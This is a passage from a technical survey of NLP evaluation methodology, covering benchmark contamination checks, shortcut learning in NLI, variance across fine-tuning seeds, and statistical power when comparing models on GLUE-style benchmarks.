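If the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) from the test items. A 13-gram match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a short sentence like "The man is asleep" appears in any large corpus. A match with a premise also doesn't show that the corpus contains the hypothesis or the label. The search misses almost all reworded copies. Of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found for two programming benchmarks, a 13-gram check detected 6.1% for one and 0.1% for the other.

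Without access to the corpus, researchers can examine how likely the model finds each token of an item. Unfamiliar text should contain more tokens that surprise the model. The method Min-K%++ gives token xₜ the score

zₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − μₜ) / σₜ,

where x₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens that the model could have produced there. It then averages the lowest K% of scores in the item. A higher average suggests that the model has seen the text.

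The method performs poorly when researchers know which texts were in the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared texts from OLMo2's training data with similar texts that were absent from it. They report the AUC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Min-K%++ reached 0.51 on pretraining text and 0.56 over all training stages, while the best method reached 0.68. When they stopped matching the two groups on features such as vocabulary and date, one method's AUC changed by 0.42. NLI datasets differ in source and style, so a difference between their scores might be unrelated to whether the model saw them in training.

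Another approach is to ask the model to fill in a missing part of a test item. A correct answer is weak evidence of exposure if context makes the missing word easy to guess. Boglioni and colleagues tried a completion test and Min-K%++, with mostly inconclusive results. The completion test had an AUC of only 0.49 in Shi and colleagues' study of OLMo2, so neither method could be expected to reveal much. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes how averaging over a whole dataset can strengthen a weak signal, but this requires comparable items the model has not seen.

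Finding copies of test items in the pretraining data does not show that they raised the score. LLaMA's 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.8 on contaminated items of the HellaSwag benchmark and 63.5 on clean ones, but the contaminated items might have been easier. Retraining without the copies gives better evidence. *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed the HellaSwag overlaps it had detected in its corpus and trained a new model, which did no worse.

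*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's mid-training data contained complete validation or test splits, some of them in FLAN. Retraining on cleaned data lowered scores on the reading benchmarks DROP and SQuAD but raised the score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The cleaning also removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the lower DROP score could reflect less practice on the task as well as the removal of leaked answers.

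### Removing the words a reader would need

NLI models still get many answers right after all the nouns are deleted from the input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis investigated whether memorisation or shortcuts explain this. A model that had memorised an item might recognise it without the nouns, while one that relied on shortcuts would not need them as long as cues such as "not" and "never" remained.

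They prompted eight language models without fine-tuning them, and also tested RoBERTa and other fine-tuned models. Each test damaged the premise and hypothesis in some way, for example by removing all the nouns or verbs, shuffling the words, or keeping only nouns and verbs. The share of above-chance performance that a model retains is

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s is the score and c is chance. RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so with c = 33.3%, R is 72%.

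Damaged inputs also pushed the language models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Where answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%.

The table gives R for the original datasets and for two sets of new items, one in MNLI's style and one without its best-known cues.

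| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
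| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Every model that answered directly retained 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The two OLMo 3 models had similar results, so size made little difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the contrast comes from the datasets, not the models.

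The contrast alone doesn't show that MNLI's artefacts are the cause, because ANLI's questions might depend more on nouns. When verbs were removed instead, models that answered directly retained 50–81% on MNLI and 47–66% on ANLI, a much smaller difference.

### Does exposure explain the results?

If the memorisation account is right, models should hold up best on the text they have seen most. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo2's pretraining data for 13-grams from each item. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Yet the models' performance fell far more on ANLI. Only 1–4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset appeared in the pretraining data.

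The other two indicators gave no sign that MNLI was unusually familiar. Min-K%++ scores for OLMo 3 32B were highest on ANLI's first two rounds, which probably reflects familiarity with Wikipedia. Qwen's scores did not show this pattern. Qwen guessed a masked word correctly on 43–70% of items in the sentence-pair tasks, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. With such words excluded, its accuracy fell to 23–35% and was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

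Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises they had found against the remaining items. Across four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage, only seven of the 80 differences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about four. Of the seven, some were positive and some negative. The average difference was −0.8 points, so exposure to the premise did not seem to protect a model.

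These checks cover only some kinds of exposure. The search sampled two 13-grams from each sentence or passage, so it would miss reworded copies. It covered OLMo2's main pretraining data but not the mid-training mixture that contains FLAN. It also found too few hypotheses to compare separately. The results are therefore good evidence that pretraining on the source texts did not matter much, but weaker evidence about labelled copies.

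Shortcuts did predict which items at least some models still got right after words were removed. Like Gururangan and colleagues before them, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI into easy items, which a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. When they removed nouns, the models lost less on easy items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes negation words, all three models lost more on the easy items.

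### New items with old cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new test items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 to rule out recall. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 168 items by following MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 under instructions that forbade MNLI's best-known cues. The other 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same article.

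The models' robustness on MNLI carried over to new items, which should not have happened if it came from memorisation. With nouns removed, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. The models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right when the text was intact, so those items were not too hard for them.

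However, the cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and if more of their meaning is in nouns and verbs, this could help explain both results. A comparison within the MNLI-style items avoids this problem. Removing nouns lowered scores by 11–28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the confidence interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models. This is the strongest evidence in the study that models use MNLI's cues.

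The study does not show where the models learned these shortcuts. None of the eight models was fine-tuned on MNLI for the study, so they may have picked up its patterns from labelled NLI data in pretraining. They may also associate negation with contradiction because of ordinary language use. Because the test items are new, the models cannot have memorised them, but they may have been trained on similar ones. Exposure and shortcuts could therefore both be part of the explanation.

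The shortcut account fits the hosted models, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accessed through providers' servers, less well on MNLI itself. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of what the account predicts, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that they cannot rule out that these models memorised MNLI, because the training data are unknown. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It is hard to tell whether reasoning made the difference, because the sample was small and there was no way to correct for answer bias.

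The study has other limits, most of which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis state. They used one prompt per task and a simple classifier to identify easy items. Most of the new items were checked by only one volunteer each, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The MNLI-style items also contain stronger cues than MNLI does, since the hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them and 54.3% on MNLI. The new items may therefore exaggerate how much shortcuts help on the original benchmark.

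Background knowledge can also make a model robust to missing words. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance without seeing the evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the models probably knew many of the answers already.

### New items, open data and private tests

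Items written after a model's training cut-off cannot have been in its training data, unless they are reworded versions of older ones. This only helps if the cut-off is known, and some models, such as Qwen3.8, have no published cut-off. Once the items are public, later models may train on them. New test sets also tend to be small, and at 80% accuracy, a score on 168 items has a standard error of about three percentage points. A new test set can also reproduce an old one's artefacts, as the MNLI-style items did, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend also reporting a hypothesis-only analysis.

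With open pretraining data, researchers can look for copies of test items, compare a model's results on seen and unseen items, and retrain without the copies if they can afford to. But a search has to cover every stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in data from OLMo 3's final training stages, even though the developers had tried to remove test items. The developers have since fixed this. The size of the data is another obstacle. Boglioni and colleagues chose not to search OLMo2's corpus because doing so was harder than they had expected.

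A private test set keeps its labels hidden, and its texts too if nobody publishes the items. GLUE hides only the test labels of most tasks. Its development sets, which many researchers use as ID test sets, have public labels, so they are more exposed. Even if a test set is secret, a model may have been trained on its source texts or on similar examples. Testing a hosted model reveals the items to its provider, and outsiders cannot check a private set for wrong labels or artefacts unless its owners share it.

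## How much do the results change when the same fine-tuning is repeated?

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI again with a different seed barely changes its in-distribution score, but can change its accuracy on some out-of-distribution examples by more than 60 points. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples.

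Accuracy on MNLI's matched development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then tested all 100 models on HANS, the challenge set for overlap shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| HANS examples | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
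| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| – subject–object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| – phrase with a preposition | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| – passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

The original HANS study fine-tuned BERT in a single run, which scored 16% on the lexical overlap examples and 0% on subject–object swaps. Another seed could have given 50% and 60%, respectively. The finding that BERT fails on passives and subsequences is much more reliable, since no run did well on either.

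### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave a name to the condition behind such results. Training is underspecified when the data do not determine which of several equally accurate rules a model learns. If f and g are two such rules, then

acc(f, P) ≈ acc(g, P), but acc(f, Q) and acc(g, Q) can be far apart.

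Both rules fit the training data and the ID test set about equally well, so an arbitrary factor such as the order of the examples can determine which one the model learns. Getting all 261 of MNLI's counterexamples to the lexical overlap shortcut wrong lowers a model's training accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many low points that training is equally likely to reach. They propose using models whose design more strongly favours some rules over others, or training sets that cover more constructions. The earlier HANS experiment supports the second proposal, because BERT scored 100% after training on examples from the HANS templates.

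### Separate regions of the loss surface

The loss surface is the model's error, as measured by the loss, at every possible setting of its weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used it to compare McCoy's 100 models. They took the weights θ_A and θ_B of two models and computed the loss on MNLI at points along the straight line between them,

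θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1.

If the loss rises well above that of the two end points, a barrier separates the models. There was no barrier between two models that both did well on HANS's lexical overlap examples, or between two that both did badly. But there were large barriers between models that did well and models that did badly, so the two groups seem to occupy separate basins. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into clusters using only these barriers, and the clusters predicted accuracy on the lexical overlap examples well. They found similar clusters among models trained on QQP, and those clusters matched differences in accuracy on PAWS.

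Longer training did not usually move a model to the other basin. QQP models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

Models that did well on HANS's constituent examples tended to be in the cluster that failed on lexical overlap, so the two clusters may just rely on different shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues also point out that in-distribution performance differs between the clusters. The clusters might therefore reflect small differences in how well the models learned MNLI, as well as a choice between equally accurate rules.

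Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the groups differ. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining models from different groups lowered accuracy substantially only when more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first model. The test needs no OOD data, but they used HANS scores to form the groups and did not try to discover them automatically.

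### Test-set noise and real differences

A run can score higher because its model is more accurate on the whole distribution, or because it happens to get a few more of these particular test examples right. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise. Over many runs on a test set of n examples, the variance of the error rate is

Var(error) = (1/n²) Σ Var(eᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

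The first term is there even if all the models are equally good, because each run makes somewhat different mistakes. The second term grows when runs that do well on one example also tend to do well on others, as they would if some models were really better.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, estimates the real variance between models by subtracting the first term and rescaling:

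real variance = n/(n − 1) × [Var(error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(eᵢ)].

This equals the average covariance between two different examples. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC. The last column below follows from squaring the two standard deviations.

| Model | Standard deviation on test set | Estimated real standard deviation | Share of variance that is real |
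|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so the advantage of a good seed was mostly limited to one set of examples. For BERT-large, runs that did well on the validation set usually did well on the test set too.

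Jordan also shows how much test-set noise to expect. The result assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them label certain examples "entailment", about 30% of those examples really are entailment. For k labels, the variance on the test set is then at least

error rate / (k × n),

and for two labels it is about equal to this if the models are equally good. MNLI has three labels and 9,815 matched development examples, and BERT's error rate is about 16%, so the standard deviation should be at least 0.23 points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span about 1.2 points, which is the range that McCoy and colleagues observed. The differences on MNLI could therefore be entirely test-set noise.

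The differences between runs on HANS are too large to come from independent errors on individual examples. The standard deviation in accuracy on subject–object swaps was 17 percentage points, whereas independent errors on 1,000 examples, with a mean accuracy of 19%, would produce at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or 1.2 points.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) used the same decomposition in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* and found that covariance between examples caused most of the instability on challenge sets. After adjusting for test set size, they found standard deviations up to 27 times as large as on MNLI. Sentences made from one template test nearly the same thing, so a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. A thousand such sentences can measure one ability precisely, but they provide much less evidence about language understanding than a thousand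 varied examples.

### Runs that fail to learn the task

Some of the variation comes from runs in which the model barely learns anything. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, pairing each of several sets of initial weights for the last layer with each of several data orders. The initial weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation. On the three smaller tasks, MRPC, RTE and CoLA, some runs scored about the same as always giving the most common label.

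Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are significantly better than others, but they compared the best and worst seeds after seeing the scores. Even with 25 equally good seeds, this comparison would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Most of their eight p-values are about that size or larger, although two are far smaller.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failed runs to vanishing gradients. Early in training, the signal that adjusts the weights became so small in the lower layers that those layers stopped learning. Nearly all the failures disappeared when they trained on 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, which is evidence against the common explanation that small datasets cause the failures. To prevent failures, they trained for 20 passes instead of three and restored a correction, missing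 from BERT's original code, that keeps the first steps small. The table shows means and standard deviations for BERT-large over 25 seeds.

| Task | Original settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to differences in generalisation, because runs with nearly the same training loss still had different development scores. On RTE, much of this variation could instead be test-set noise. With 277 examples and an error rate of 32.7%, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Mosbach and colleagues observed.

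These changes might not make OOD scores stable. McCoy's 100 runs all learned MNLI about equally well and still differed greatly on HANS.

### Newer models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers seldom repeat the fine-tuning of large models because of the cost. When they do, the amount of variation between runs differs widely across studies. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for one method over three runs of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations for the smaller Qwen3-4B were between one and three points, but they reached 5.6 on maths and 6.9 on code.

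The amount of variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance across five seeds of 0.24 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and 18.2 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.5 and 4.3 points. On average, two runs on RTE gave the same answer to only 72% of examples.

Error bars usually reflect only the limited number of test questions and leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance due to the limited number of questions. A large enough effect can still be clear despite this variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 over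 five runs. But fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so that conclusion did not depend on the seed.

Newer models can also vary greatly out of distribution. In the study by Boglioni and colleagues, OLMo2-32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on 128 MNLI examples, with a spread of ±24.8 points over three runs. If the spread is a standard deviation, two runs scored about 96% and one about 53%, which is close to chance, so none scored near the average. The spread on MNLI itself was ±12.0, so the weak run had probably not learned the training task well.

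### Choosing a checkpoint

Scores can also change a lot within a single run. Zhou and colleagues tracked BERT during training and found that its MNLI and SNLI scores were steady, while its scores on two challenge sets, HANS and a test of numerical reasoning, fluctuated. The numerical reasoning score could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next. MNLI and SNLI scores had a rank correlation above 0.95 during training, but both correlated much less with challenge-set scores, so the checkpoint with the best MNLI score might do badly on a challenge set.

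Boglioni and colleagues found that OPT's OOD scores fluctuated widely during fine-tuning, but OLMo2's did not. They do not explain the difference, though the models' pretraining data is one possible cause.

If OOD scores swing, the reported result depends on how researchers choose the checkpoint.

| Chosen for its score on | OOD labels needed to choose | What the OOD test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
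| ID validation data | None | Accuracy in a domain with no labelled examples |
| OOD validation data, separate from the test set | A small sample | Accuracy in a domain with a few labelled examples |
| The OOD test set | The whole test set | The best result at any checkpoint, which is too high an estimate of accuracy on new data |

In a study of few-shot fine-tuning, Mosbach and colleagues compared selecting checkpoints by ID score with selecting them by score on the OOD test set. They trained OPT models on 16 examples of MNLI or RTE and tested them on HANS's lexical overlap examples. With ID selection, only the largest models did well on HANS. With selection on HANS itself, smaller models did too, and seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE scored at least as well on HANS as in distribution. Training therefore did produce checkpoints that performed well OOD, but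 they could not be identified from ID scores.

The researchers acknowledge that choosing checkpoints on the full test set is unrealistic, since anyone with that many labelled examples could train on them instead. They used ID selection for their main statistical comparison with in-context learning. They also found that 50 OOD examples were enough to identify good checkpoints of OPT-13B. Scores on the 50 examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. At 70% accuracy, a score from 50 examples has a standard error of 6.5 points, so 50 examples can distinguish checkpoints that differ by tens of points but not those that differ by two or three.

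### How picking the best run inflates a score

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose researchers fine-tune BERT-base on MRPC ten times and report the run with the best test score. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.80 points, they will report a score about 1.2 points above the average run. Only 7% of the variance is real, so on new examples the chosen model will be only about 0.1 points better than average. For BERT-large, the reported gain will be about 3.4 points and the real gain about 3.0. (This is a rougher estimate, because failed runs make the scores less like a normal distribution.)

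The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, even if every model is equally accurate. Dodge and colleagues ran 625 trials on RTE, and their best run scored 77.3% on the development set, compared with about 70% in earlier work with the same model. If every model had a true accuracy of 70%, Jordan's formula would give a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best of 625 normal draws is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run would be expected to score about 77%. Some of the 625 models may really have been better, but their best score is not evidence of that.

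Picking the best checkpoint inflates the score in the same way. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, though, so 20 of them give fewer chances of a lucky score than 20 separate runs. A checkpoint chosen on the OOD test set may really be better on that kind of data, but its score still overstates what a user without OOD labels could achieve, because that user would have no way to identify it.

### How many seeds a margin requires

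Suppose two methods differ by a true margin of d points, and the standard deviation between runs is s for both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d²

runs of each method. The table applies this to the standard deviations reported above.

| Test | s | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
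|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 11 | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |
| BERT-large on RTE, new settings | 2.7 | 115 | 29 | 5 | under 5 |
| BERT-base on HANS, lexical overlap where the shortcut fails | 12 | 2,261 | 566 | 91 | 23 |
| BERT-base on HANS, subject–object swap | 17 | 4,537 | 1,135 | 182 | 46 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic when there are few runs, because it treats s as known. With three runs of each method, a common choice, the difference on HANS's lexical overlap examples would have to be about 27 points to meet the same standard.

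Running more seeds gives a more precise average on the same test examples, but does not make up for a small or unrepresentative test set. A hundred runs on RTE's 277 development examples could show very precisely which method does better on those examples, while leaving doubt about which would do better on a different set of 277.

Repeating the fine-tuning also doesn't measure variation from pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on artificial data about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities in the same part of the world, and tested it on cities in different parts. The models had similar pretraining losses, and half reached at least 89% accuracy in distribution, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When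 Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

The task is artificial, and the scores are somewhat inflated because each OOD score is the highest that a model reached during fine-tuning. But the experiment shows that the evidence a comparison needs depends on its purpose. Several fine-tuning runs are enough for choosing how to fine-tune one released model. A claim that one architecture or pretraining method generalises better than another also requires several pretrained models of each kind, which few researchers can afford.

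## What does a small difference in average score across tasks show?

A small difference between two macro-averages shows little until we know which tasks and how many test items produced it. On GLUE's development sets, for example, a model can raise its average over eight tasks by half a point just by answering 11 more of RTE's 277 examples correctly.

### A lead of 1.8 points

ELECTRA-large and T5-large have the two highest averages on GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues' set of OOD tests for GLUE tasks. ELECTRA-large leads by 1.81 points. The last column of the table shows each task's contribution to that lead, which is the difference between the two models' scores on the task divided by eight.

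| Task | ELECTRA-large | T5-large | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.67 | 93.83 | +0.84 | +0.11 |
| MNLI | 76.94 | 76.36 | +0.58 | +0.07 |
| QNLI | 80.44 | 81.72 | −1.28 | −0.16 |
| RTE | 78.74 | 81.52 | −2.78 | −0.35 |
| MRPC | 69.96 | 72.66 | −2.70 | −0.34 |
| QQP | 77.24 | 72.26 | +4.98 | +0.62 |
| STS-B | 81.14 | 77.86 | +3.28 | +0.41 |
| CoLA | 37.85 | 26.30 | +11.55 | +1.44 |
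| Macro-average | 74.62 | 72.81 | +1.81 | |

CoLA alone supplies 1.44 of the 1.81 points. Without it, ELECTRA-large leads by 0.42.

A sign test looks only at who wins each task. ELECTRA-large wins five of eight. If each model were equally likely to win any task, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

p = 2 × (56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.73.

The test assumes the tasks are independent, and it ignores the size of each win. It also has little power with only eight tasks. Even a 7–1 split gives p = 0.07, so a model has to win all eight for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

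A paired t-test does use the sizes. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, which depends on how much the differences vary between tasks:

t = 1.81 / (4.79 / √8) = 1.07.

This gives p of about 0.32 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.8 points. The test assumes that the eight differences are independent draws from a roughly normal distribution, which CoLA's difference of 11.55 points makes doubtful. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes datasets for comparing classifiers, attributes many of the problems with such tests to having too few datasets, typically 20 or fewer. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative, gives p = 0.46. It ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks instead of the values, so CoLA's difference counts only as the largest of eight.

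A t near 1 is typical of a lead that depends on a single task. If a model gains on one task and ties on the others, t is exactly 1 however large the gain, because the gain raises the mean difference and its standard error equally. If a model gained half a point on every task, its average lead would be much smaller than ELECTRA-large's, but the evidence that it was ahead across tasks would be much stronger (p = 0.008 by the sign test).

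### Averaging different metrics

GLUE-X follows GLUE in averaging accuracy, F1 and correlation coefficients, even though a one-point difference means something different on each scale. Where a task has two metrics, Yang and colleagues average those first.

CoLA shows how much the mix of metrics can matter. If a test set has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and a model makes errors equally often on both, then

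Matthews correlation = 2 × accuracy − 1.

One point of accuracy therefore adds two points of Matthews correlation. If these conditions hold for CoLA's OOD test, the two models' scores correspond to accuracies of 68.9% and 63.2%, and ELECTRA-large leads on CoLA by 5.8 points instead of 11.6. Scoring CoLA by accuracy would then reduce its overall lead from 1.8 to 1.1 points without any change in its answers.

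F1 has the opposite effect on some tasks. If two-thirds of the pairs in a test set are paraphrases, a model that always answers "paraphrase" has an accuracy of 66.7% and an F1 of 80. That leaves only 20 points between the trivial score and a perfect one, compared with 100 points on CoLA, where the trivial score on Matthews correlation is 0. Closing the same fraction of the gap therefore moves the average much less on this task than on CoLA.

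One could first rescale each task's scores to run from 0 to 1,

(score − low) / (high − low),

but someone has to choose the low and high values. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tried this on a benchmark of 19 image tasks. The top two models, Sup-Rotation and Sup-Exemplar, averaged 68.0% and 67.6%. After rescaling, Sup-Exemplar led by 89.5 to 88.4. The researchers had taken the low and high values from the scores of the models themselves, so adding a very weak or very strong model could change the scale for all the others.

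### How many items does a one-point gain need?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When two models answer the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong do not help to separate them. McNemar's test therefore uses only b, the number of items that the first model alone gets right, and c, the number that the second alone gets right:

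χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

The difference is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84. If exactly one model is right on a share q of all items, and the true difference in accuracy is d, the number of items needed for 80% power is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d² = 7.84 q / d².

Suppose q is 10% and d is one percentage point, so that only the first model is right on 5.5% of items and only the second is right on 4.5%. Then n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 7,800. In GLUE, only the MNLI and QQP development sets are that large. RTE's has 277 examples, which give about an 8% chance of detecting this gain. The smallest gain detectable with 80% power on that set is 5.3 points.

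When power is low, the results that do reach significance also tend to overstate the true gain. On RTE, an observed difference would have to be at least 3.7 points to be significant, nearly four times the true gain. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) consider a similar case with 500 items, a true gain of two points and the same 10% disagreement. They estimate that power would be 25% and that significant results would overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

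Card and colleagues also estimated the smallest gain over the best GLUE system of May 2020 that each official test set could detect with 80% power. They compared each estimate with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
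| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers and estimate that only 46% had adequate statistical power and about 51% would have been significant. Most of the papers reported no significance test. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest gain that could be reliably detected. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

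The detectable gains in the table are fairly small because the best systems agreed on most items. Weaker models agree less. Card and colleagues fitted a formula to the predictions of ten strong models,

agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (difference in accuracy).

For two models with accuracies near 75%, which are common out of distribution, the formula predicts that exactly one model is right on about 15% of items. Detecting a one-point gain would then take about 12,000 items. This is only a rough guide, since the formula comes from GLUE's own test sets, but it suggests that an out-of-distribution test set needs to be larger than an in-distribution one to detect the same gain.

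McNemar's test does not work for F1 or Matthews correlation, which are not averages over items. For these, Card and colleagues recommend a randomisation test. The researcher flips a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two models' predictions, then recomputes the difference in the metric over all items. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference would arise by chance if the two models were interchangeable.

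### If the tasks are fixed

Researchers disagree about what to treat as variable when comparing two average scores. On one view, the benchmark's tasks are exactly the tasks of interest, so the list of tasks is fixed, while the test items are a sample and training runs vary. This view suits someone choosing a model for these eight tasks, or a leaderboard whose stated goal is the average over a fixed list.

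The uncertainty in the average then comes from the uncertainty within each task. If tasks have equal weight, there are J of them, and the errors on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

SE = (1/J) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_J²),

where SEⱼ is the standard error of the difference on task j. Assume for simplicity that all eight tasks use accuracy and that exactly one model is right on 10% of items. On GLUE's development sets, the standard error is then 0.38 points, so a half-point lead is well within the noise. RTE and MRPC, the two smallest sets, account for two-thirds of the variance.

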